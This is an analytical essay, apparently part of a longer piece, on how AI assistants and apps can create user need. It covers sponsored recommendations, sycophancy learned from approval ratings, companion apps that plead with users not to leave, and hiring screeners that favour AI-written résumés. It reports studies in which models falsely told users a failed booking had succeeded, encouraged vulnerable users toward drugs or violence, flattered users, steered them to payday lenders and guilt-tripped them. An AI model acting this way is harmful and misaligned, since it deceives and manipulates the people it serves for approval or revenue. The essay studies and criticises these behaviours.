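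These experiments don't show how often real advisers overtreat. The agents chose from a menu that included cheating, and never had to persuade a customer. They always knew the correct diagnosis, whereas a real assistant may recommend too much because it is unsure. Nobody retrained the models on their profits, so the experiments provide little evidence about what selection for profit would produce. The zeros for overtreatment are largely due to the costs in the economic model, where billing for a big treatment without providing it is cheaper than providing it.

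### Assistants with sponsors

Studies of sponsored recommendations are closer to real use. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and many shops and travel sites already have assistants that recommend what they sell.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as booking assistants for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. In more than half of their trials, 18 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

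The traveller needed a flight anyway, so this resembles overcharging. Another of their experiments is closer to overtreatment. A user asks for help with a problem that the model can solve by itself, and the model's instructions name a sponsor that sells the same kind of help. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsor's service 31% of the time, although the user no longer needed it.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on ten downloadable models and two from OpenAI. When the user asked for help with a maths problem, the downloadable models promoted a sponsored study service in 68% of replies on average. GPT-4o did so in only 4%, which suggests that developers can largely prevent such promotion. However, the researchers counted almost any mention of a sponsor as promotion, and mentioning a study service is very different from convincing a student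 that she can't manage without one.

The worst results came when the user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders. The ten downloadable models promoted payday loans in 96% of replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. A payday loan can create the need for another, because repaying it with interest may leave the borrower short the next month.

Maier and colleagues also varied the commission, which helps with the origin test. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model followed an instruction and adjusted to what the user could afford, but it hardly responded to how much the company earned. If a real assistant behaved this way, the intent to profit would be that of whoever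 wrote the instruction.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether such steering works on people. They randomly marked a fifth of the books in a large catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book. Of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored one. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but didn't try to persuade, the share was 26.8%, so persuasion accounted for most of the increase.

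Fewer than one in four of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. Warning other participants in advance and labelling the sponsored books lowered the share who chose one to 55.5%, but that drop could be due to chance. Readers can learn from a label that somebody paid for the recommendation, but not which books the chatbot would have suggested otherwise.

Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and could decide again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Only about a third had kept the book at first, so the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of them. Because the alternative was a dollar, the result doesn't show how many would have picked a different book. Some may have liked what they chose, since a random sponsored book is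 no worse than any other.

### Asking a second model

A customer who distrusts a mechanic can take the car to another garage. Asking another chatbot is much easier, and should expose steering that comes from one company's instructions. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random, so a model without those instructions should not consistently favor the same ones.

The first assistant may still have an advantage if it remembers the user's circumstances and the second has to ask about them again. Xu and colleagues' dishonest expert relies on the same advantage, since customers return to avoid the trouble of starting again elsewhere. Letting users move their chat history from one assistant to another would make second opinions easier to get.

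Users can sometimes get an honest answer from the first assistant. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the downloadable models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. The table may have contributed little, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight reduced the rate to 2.4% in the downloadable models. Either request works only for users who know what they want, so neither would help someone who has run out of money and asks what to do.

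A second opinion can also fail because of what the first assistant asked. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine an assistant that asks mainly about a sponsored product's strengths. Suppose it asks a shopper how much she cares about sound quality in headphones, but never about comfort. An honest second model that reads her truthful answers may still recommend the sponsored pair, even if she would have cared more about comfort. She should describe what she wants to the second model afresh instead of pasting in the first conversation.

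The hardest case is a bias that all the models share. Suppose two assistants each recommend an unnecessary course to 30 people in every 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will recommend it to only about 9 people, so about 21 of the 30 people the first assistant misled will get a different view from the second. If they make the same mistakes, all 30 will get the same advice twice and probably trust it more.

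Models seem to share a bias in favour of AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five suggestions about what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody can say how often it should appear, so they also asked for salary estimates, which could be compared with official records.

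In pairs of closely matched jobs, the ones with AI in the title actually paid 2.7% more. When the models were given the same job details with only the title changed, the AI title raised their salary estimates by 10.2%. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for comparable non-AI jobs. The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement, because *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models do not consistently favour algorithms over people.

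A student who takes an AI course because of an inflated salary estimate has a need that an honest adviser would not have given her. AI companies may gain if more people learn to use their products, but the studies contain no evidence that any company trained its models to bring this about. The models learned from text written during years of excitement about AI, so the bias could easily be a by-product of training. It might also persist partly because it does not harm the companies that could correct it, which is a weaker charge than saying the bias was selected for.

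Comparing models cannot settle the matter, because they may all share the same bias. Trabelsi and colleagues found the bias by checking the models' answers against outside salary records and by changing a single word in the question. A student can also ask about the same job with "AI" removed from its title, and she will learn more from published salaries than from asking another model.

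## Chatbots trained on user approval and companion apps that discourage leaving

Chatbots are the hardest case for telling behavior a company intended from behavior that selection produced. If the analysts read the Polish trains' software correctly, somebody typed in the coordinates of a competitor's yard. But a chatbot can come to flatter its users, or plead with them not to log off, without anyone writing such a rule or wanting the result. Training the chatbot on what users approve of, or keeping whichever version they use most, is enough to produce this behavior.

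### How approval becomes flattery

After a language model learns to predict text, its developer gets it to write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some scores come from paid raters or other models, and some come from users pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons.

Suppose people often ask a chatbot about a quarrel with their partner. Half the time it asks how the partner sees things, and 60% of users approve. The other half of the time it tells them they are right, and 70% approve. Of every 100 answers, users approve 30 of the first kind and 35 of the second. If the company trains the next version to imitate the approved answers, that version will take the user's side 35 times out of 65, or 54% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds by 70/60, so after n rounds

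odds of taking the user's side = (70/60)ⁿ

After ten rounds, the chatbot takes the user's side 82% of the time, or odds of about 4.7 to 1. Nobody at the company chose that figure, and the users only pressed a button when they liked an answer.

Real training is more complicated, and developers add other scores to counteract flattery. But the same thing can happen with continued use. If a company tests two versions and keeps the one that gets more messages, a version that ends every answer with a question may win whether or not the questions help anybody. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises this possibility for recommender systems, where repeated retraining and tuning could favour manipulative strategies that work over months, even if each round of training optimizes only for the next click.

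### A model that learned whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations and trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones.

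In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. They rewarded it for encouraging them, and it began doing so within a few rounds.

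Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. Each user came with a short description, which for susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. These descriptions let the model earn approval from both groups by encouraging the susceptible users and giving the other 98% sound advice. If it had been forced to treat everyone alike, encouragement would have earned less approval than sound advice, because nearly all users rated encouragement poorly. The model still learned to target the susceptible users when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

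The researchers tried two main remedies. First they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. Then they had another model remove harmful conversations before training. That helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip.

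Williams and colleagues chose simulated users who would reward bad behaviour, so their results don't show how often real people would reward it. Their conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, which is too short for anyone to become dependent. When they tried longer conversations, the training became unstable.

Sharma and colleagues later looked through real users' conversations with Claude for ones that could distort the user's beliefs, lead them to judgements that did not reflect their values, or have them act against those values. Conversations where they rated this risk moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A model trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. Sharma and colleagues accept that users may have approved simply because they like having someone else decide.

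Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, although about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The rate seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations with user feedback, possibly because different people were leaving it. These figures don't measure dependence, which Sharma and colleagues assess separately and which requires more than a preference for asking Claude first. Most of the figures describe what a conversation could lead to, but some users said afterwards that they regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, including one who said "it wasn't me".

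### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues separate four things that people can mean when they call this behaviour manipulation, as they often do. The system has an incentive if the behaviour would raise its score in training. It has intent if it acts through some process of reasoning or planning about its goal. The behaviour is covert to the extent that the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to influence them, and harmful if they would have been better off without it.

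The false booking was covert and harmful, and the ratings gave the model an incentive to lie. Intent is harder to establish. When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified encouraging a drug user as good for the user. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

This kind of intent belongs to the model, whereas the origin test usually concerns the company's intent. Either can exist without the other. A model might plan to deceive people to get a good rating although nobody at the company wanted it to, or a manager might order a tactic that the model carries out without any plan.

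An incentive to manipulate users is, by itself, weak evidence that a model does so, because training may never produce the behaviour that would be rewarded. Models can also behave manipulatively without such an incentive, because they learn from novels and websites in which people plead, sulk and lie.

### Advice that keeps a quarrel going

Flattery creates a need only if it does more than please people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people in a dispute. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

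They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

This could create problems that bring people back to the chatbot. A man who would have apologised to his sister might decide that he was right after all, so the quarrel drags on and he has more to complain to the chatbot about. That would be a created problem, much like the cheap repair that brings the driver back for an expensive one. Cheng and colleagues use "dependence" in their title to mean that people said, after one conversation, that they intended to use the chatbot again. The study did not follow them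 afterwards, so nobody knows whether their quarrels lasted longer or whether they went back.

The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the other chatbot criticized people and some may just have disliked that. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

Another of their experiments is relevant to the disclosure test. They showed people identical replies and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the AI less, yet its flattery swayed them just as much. This shows only that naming the source doesn't help. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective or honest, so they didn't realize that the chatbot would probably have sided with their opponent too. A better test would show them the advice the chatbot gave the other person in the quarrel.

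### Wanting a chatbot more without being better off

A single conversation can't show the effects of months of use. The best evidence on longer use comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a four-week randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). They adjusted the internal workings of a Meta model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

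At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also grew sadder each week about conversations ending, and this sadness rose faster with the warm versions. Averaged over the month, warmth increased this sadness by 6 points and people's desire to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6 points. It had no discernible effect on their depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

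So wanting did rise without a matching benefit. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, though, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at the end of a month's routine is natural. The randomized comparison was between warm and cold versions, so it shows that warmth added nothing to people's wellbeing, but it can't show that a month with a chatbot did them no good. The participants also weren't especially lonely, and lonelier people might have gained more.

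Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a warning sign of dependency. The largest group, 45%, came to both want and like it more. The 23% figure is less worrying than it sounds because chance alone would produce a higher one. By their figures, about 68% of participants came to want their chatbot more and 41% came to like it less, so if the two changes had been unrelated, 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both. The comparison between versions is stronger evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

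If we take the cold versions as the baseline for the counterfactual test, the warmth accounts for the 6 extra points of sadness, and the rest of the sadness comes from the attachment people form to almost anything they talk to every day.

The trial also suggests how selecting chatbots by user ratings could favour warmth. Warmth appeals most at first, so a company that collects ratings after single conversations misses the later decline in its appeal. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was slightly less warm than the version that people in the trial found most appealing. Training on ratings would produce that trend, but so would developers deciding that a friendly assistant is nicer to use.

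### Companions that object to goodbyes

Companion apps sell the relationship itself, and most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or extras. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at a secret or pretending to grab their arm. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai.

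The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it never discouraged users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with the other five as a sign that a company's aims shape its app's behaviour. One app is weak evidence for that, especially since Chai carries advertising and still had the lowest rate of the other five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also talked to popular characters. Where users write the characters, as on Character.ai, some of the clinginess may come from the writers and from the other users who made those characters popular.

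The tactics keep people in the chat for another minute or two. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, those who got a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, while those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this, and anger explained some of the replies to the pushier tactics, but enjoyment explained none of it. About three quarters of the people who kept typing repeated that they were leaving.

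In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to speak badly of it. The replies a company chooses to keep therefore depend on what it measures. A company that keeps whichever replies lengthen today's session will end up with companions that plead with users to stay, while one that measures who is still subscribed next year might remove the pleading.

An audit of replies can't show whether somebody designed them, training rewarded them or the model picked them up from fiction. It would help to change how the company is paid and see whether the goodbyes change. The goodbyes also differ from the false booking in being less covert. A companion that begs someone to stay is asking openly, although the user can't see whether the begging earns the company money.

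For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. Some companions claimed to understand the user as nobody else did. When one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her even if others did not understand. Such remarks can manufacture a need by making a person's other sources of company look worse than they are. If her parents would have understood had she explained, the companion hid another source of support from her.

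Companion chatbots also claimed to have needs of their own. One kept asking a woman, morning after morning, whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. The only sign that anything was wrong came from the app itself, which makes this an invented problem that the user was expected to solve.

In the most alarming case, a companion threatened to kill itself if a young woman left. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the model may just have been playing the part. It is more suspicious that one woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments, because she used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay. Nobody has shown that the company arranged this. It would be useful to know whether paying subscribers have fewer arguments.

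Sixteen volunteers can show that these things happen but not how often, and a few of them had already posted publicly about their relationships.

### Loneliness before and after the app

Loneliness existed before companion apps. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Many couldn't afford a therapist or had lost one when they changed jobs or moved. Others worked alone at home or were afraid of wearing out their friends. Most had started with work or study tasks and drifted into personal matters. One said the chatbot "did fill that void" and made life feel a lot less lonely. Another wished she had a person to talk to instead.

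These people needed company before they started using a companion app, but the app can still increase that need. Suppose a woman spends 20 lonely evenings a month with her app. Without it, she would have grown bored enough to join a choir and would have had only 10 lonely evenings. With a companion that encouraged her to go out, she would have had 14. Half of her present need for company is manufactured if the comparison is with no app, and 30% if it is with the more encouraging companion. Yet the app makes her feel better on any given evening, and she would truthfully say so if asked.

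The evidence on whether AI companions relieve loneliness or displace human relationships is mixed. Chen and Hiniker cite research finding that companions reduce loneliness, and also a randomised trial in which, for some groups, a companion drew time and energy away from relationships with people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm and cold versions did not differ in their effect on loneliness over a month, though a month may be too short for friendships to form or end.

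Individual companions also differ in how they respond to a user's other relationships. One sent a woman messages expressing jealousy of her boyfriend and asking why she was with him. When another woman said she wanted to talk to people instead, her companion agreed that she should, then added that she would always have it to come back to. A researcher who asked these women only how they felt after a chat would miss this difference, which would show up in how often they saw friends and whether they turned down invitations.

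### When a selected pattern becomes a choice

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's training had selected this pattern, and the company had to decide what to do about it.

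OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy limited. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, though they mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

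According to this account, user approval shaped the model in training and was then the deciding factor in its launch, so both stages favoured sycophancy. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone wanted people to rely on ChatGPT more, but it does suggest carelessness, because staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and it was against the company's own guidelines for the model.

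OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, even though its own trial users had preferred the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A company that had planned the flattery to win customers would have had a reason to keep it, perhaps toned down.

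However, this was an easy case, because users had complained publicly and the behaviour was embarrassing enough to damage the product. The withdrawal is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a milder pattern that brought people back a little more often without drawing complaints. OpenAI is also the only source for what happened inside the company, and it did not publish the results of its trial.

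OpenAI still considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, which is reasonable, since a thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before launches, and to let behaviour problems block a release. The company can keep using the ratings without keeping the flattery if it measures flattery and acts when it rises.

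As with the software bug that a manager leaves in place for its revenue, a selected pattern becomes intentional once a company knows about it, could stop it, and keeps it because it makes users rely on the product. A manager at a companion app makes that choice if she keeps replies that hint at a secret because they hold people for an extra 82 seconds, the difference found in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. If she keeps a warm tone because subscribers have told her they prefer it, she has also made a choice and is answerable for its effects, but reliance may not be her reason.

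A company that says it never checked how its app responds to goodbyes has a weaker excuse once outsiders have checked. De Freitas and colleagues named the five apps in August 2025, and any of those companies could repeat the audit on its own app with 200 goodbyes, as could anyone else. If a later audit found the same pleas at the same rate, the company would need an explanation other than ignorance.

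General knowledge that ratings tend to reward flattery is weaker evidence, because every developer can now read about it and one that uses ratings may have balanced them well. The important evidence is what the developer's staff knew about their own model and what they did next. The useful documents are therefore test results, the options staff considered and their stated reasons for choosing one.

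### Whether users would endorse it

Many people who talk to chatbots every day are glad they do, and it can seem presumptuous to tell them that somebody manufactured their need. One man told Chen and Hiniker that his companion was worth 40 dollars because it helped his mental health. People also learn to want most of the things they value, as Hayek said of literature. A friendship isn't worthless just because one side is paid.

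Users' approval is a good reason not to take such apps away from adults who want them, but it is weaker evidence about where the need came from. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship, so the chatbot itself partly produced their approval at the end. The people who called a flattering chatbot objective were endorsing something they had misunderstood. And some of those who used chatbots because they had no therapist approved of them only as the best thing they could afford. That does not make the chatbot's maker responsible for the price of therapy, but these users might no longer approve of the chatbot if therapy were cheaper.

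Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much they would like to use a service next month, before it has influenced them, and later asking whether they approve of how it has changed them. Someone who planned on half an hour a day and now spends three hours may have found something they love or may be hooked, and the second question lets them say which. A company that asks its own users these questions has an obvious conflict of interest.

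People can also endorse a companion without endorsing everything it does. The man who thinks his is worth 40 dollars might be just as happy with it if it didn't plead with him to stay when he wanted to go to bed. A company could test this by offering subscribers the same companion, with the same memory and warmth but without the pleading, and letting them switch back whenever they liked. If hardly anyone switched back, the company could no longer use its users' love of the app to defend the pleading.

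## Hiring software that prefers text written by AI

Unlike someone who installs a companion app, a job applicant doesn't choose the software that reads her application, and she may not know it is being used. In Resume Genius' *Hiring Trends Report 2026* (2026), 58% of hiring managers said they use AI to screen applications, up from 35% a year earlier. Resume Genius sells résumé tools, so it benefits if applicants worry about screening.

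If an employer's screening model scores its own prose higher, applicants need to write with that model to compete on equal terms. They didn't need it before the employer bought the software, and the model's maker gains whenever an applicant subscribes.

### Two versions of the same résumé

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for this bias with 2,245 résumés that people in 24 occupations had written before language models were common. They removed the short summary from each résumé and had nine models each write a replacement based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then judged whether its own summary or the human one was stronger.

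Both summaries described the same person, but one might still be better written, so the researchers adjusted for length, tone, vocabulary and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and an equally good human one 9%. The smallest model had no such preference. People also judged some of the pairs, and three of the larger models kept choosing their own summaries even where the judges thought the human one was better.

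The matching has a weakness, because the models wrote their summaries after reading the whole résumé but judged the summaries without seeing it. In the paper's sample, the human summary mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude", while GPT-4-turbo's mentions a degree, two languages and top customer ratings. An employer's software would have found those facts in the rest of the résumé.

In another version of the experiment, the models only polished the human summary, without adding or removing facts. Based on the paper's coefficients, GPT-4o's preference for its own version fell from 82 points to about 49, and Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B's fell from 79 to about 69. Much of the bias therefore remains when the facts are the same.

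### What an applicant gains by switching

Xu, Li and Jiang also simulated shortlisting. They entered two résumés for each of five people, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screener, and had the screener choose four of the ten for interview. Depending on the occupation, résumés with the screener's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture.

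Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for four interviews in sales, and a résumé written with the screener's model always has 1.6 times the chance of one written without it. If k of the ten use the model, then

chance without the model = 4 / (10 + 0.6k)

and the chance with it is 1.6 times that.

| Applicants using the model | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% |
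| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 5 | 49% | 31% |
| 9 | 42% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | – |

The first applicant to switch raises her chance by 20 percentage points. Once all ten have switched, each has the same 40% chance as at the start, though all may now be paying for a subscription. If one of them then stopped alone, her chance would drop to 26%.

The paper doesn't make clear whether "60% more likely" is a ratio, as assumed here, or a gap of 60 percentage points. If it is a gap, then with five users, each user would have a 70% chance and each non-user a 10% chance. Switching would be far more urgent, but everyone would still end up at 40%.

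The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 61 and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut the bias to 30 and 23 points, respectively. The vote is less impressive than it looks, because replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have halved any preference, including a preference for better candidates. The paper reports how far the bias fell, but not whether the panel could still recognise a good résumé.

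### Whether it has to be the screener's own model

Applicants depend on one supplier only if the screener prefers its own prose to that of other models, and the evidence for that preference is much weaker. In the study by Xu, Li and Jiang, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two rivals by 12 and 15.5 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. With human judgements as the measure of quality, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over its rivals'.

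Older data support this. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that models favoured their own text by only 1.9 points more than their shared preference for AI text would explain, a difference that could be chance. Żatuchin discloses owning a business that measures how AI describes brands.

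*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters out of ten. When these nine could also see the CV, the strongest preference any of them had for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none.

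In the worst combination, all the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and all the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the model they used. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more. Pagan and colleagues worry that this harms people who can't afford a better model, though many of them would probably use a free commercial chatbot instead of running a small model on a laptop.

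An applicant therefore seems to need a good commercial model, but not necessarily the one the employer uses. She may also need to sound keen on AI. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that screening models often favoured résumés that mentioned AI, and that most marked down those that stressed checking its output. Switching models doesn't help with that, because she would have to change what she says about herself.

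### Evidence from real hiring

All of these studies are experiments, and none followed applications through a real employer's software, so they can't show how often someone misses out on a job because the software prefers AI prose.

Many applicants fear a bias against AI-written text. Centrum.cz's *Lidé přepisují životopisy, aby nevypadaly jako od AI* reports an October 2026 survey by Greenhouse, a hiring software company, in which 39% of American applicants had edited an application to make it look less like AI's work. The figure was 63% among Generation Z. These edits may help with a human recruiter, but if a model biased toward AI-written text reads the application first, they remove the traits it favors.

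The best data on what happens when many applicants adopt AI come from Freelancer.com, where human employers chose among applicants. In April 2023 the site gave members paying at least $8.95 a month a button that wrote cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) estimate in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that access raised a worker's chance of hearing back by about 5%, though this result is fragile. After the launch, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, so people who carefully wrote their own letters lost out too. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which newcomers don't have.

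The ten applicants in the earlier example end up where they began only because they are equally good. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications no longer reveal anything about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These changes come from good letters becoming easy to produce, so they would occur even without a biased screener, if employers read every letter themselves.

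### Why a model would prefer AI prose

The preference may come from familiarity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models tend to give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so the model would favour that text even without recognising it as its own.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that even among the most predictable answers to coding tasks, models favoured their own, and more so when they recognised them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models scored identical text differently depending on who the label said had written it. But résumés don't carry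 such labels, and Pagan and colleagues could explain nearly all the differences between writing models by measurable features of style. Their screeners rewarded letters most for closely matching the job advertisement.

Some of the bias reported in earlier research may also be error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model judging answers to a question it cannot solve may pick the wrong one regardless of who wrote it. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant once they accounted for this.

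On present evidence, the preference is a by-product. None of these explanations depends on the bias bringing in customers. GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries is evidence against a commercial explanation, since a bias that persisted because it sold subscriptions would be unlikely to give applicants a reason to use a competitor.

That could change if one company sold both screening to employers and writing help to applicants. If it tested several screeners and kept the one that led to the most writing subscriptions, it would be selecting for the bias, even if nobody at the company knew why that screener did well. An investigator could check whether the bias shrank after the company stopped selling to applicants and retrained the screener.

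### A need that only the employer can remove

For the counterfactual test, the best baseline is a screener that gives the same facts the same score regardless of who or what phrased them. Under that baseline, the last person in the example to write her own résumé would have a 40% chance instead of 26%, so the software's preference for AI text creates her whole need for the model. It would account for less of her need if the baseline were a human recruiter who also likes polished prose.

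The disclosure test gives an odd result here, because telling applicants about the bias would increase their reliance on AI. An applicant who learns that the software marks down her own writing has a new reason to subscribe to an AI writing tool. Telling the employer is more useful. The employer can change the software's instructions or buy another screener, and has a reason to do so because the bias makes it miss good candidates.

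Employers are unlikely to notice the bias, because they never interview the people the screener rejects. But they could test for it cheaply by running a few hundred old applications through the screener twice, once as written and once after a model has polished the wording. If the polished versions score much higher, the screener is favoring applications for their wording.

An applicant can't run this test, and applying elsewhere may not help if other employers use the same software. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports on employers that shared one screening supplier. Of the people who made four applications to them, 10% were rejected every time. People were more likely to be rejected everywhere than if the employers had decided independently. A shared preference for AI prose could shut people out in the same way, though the study wasn't about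 that.

### How this differs from needing a telephone

People came to need telephones because everyone else had one, and hardly anyone would call that a manufactured need. The applicant's position looks similar, since her need for AI also grows as others adopt it, and she is at a disadvantage if she alone holds out.

Each new telephone gives everyone who already has one another person to call. But when ten applicants for four interviews all use the same model, there are still only four interviews. The screener's bias toward AI text can only move an interview from one applicant to another. Some applicants may gain from the model in other ways. For example, a nurse applying in her second language might describe her experience properly for the first time, which would also help her with an unbiased screener.

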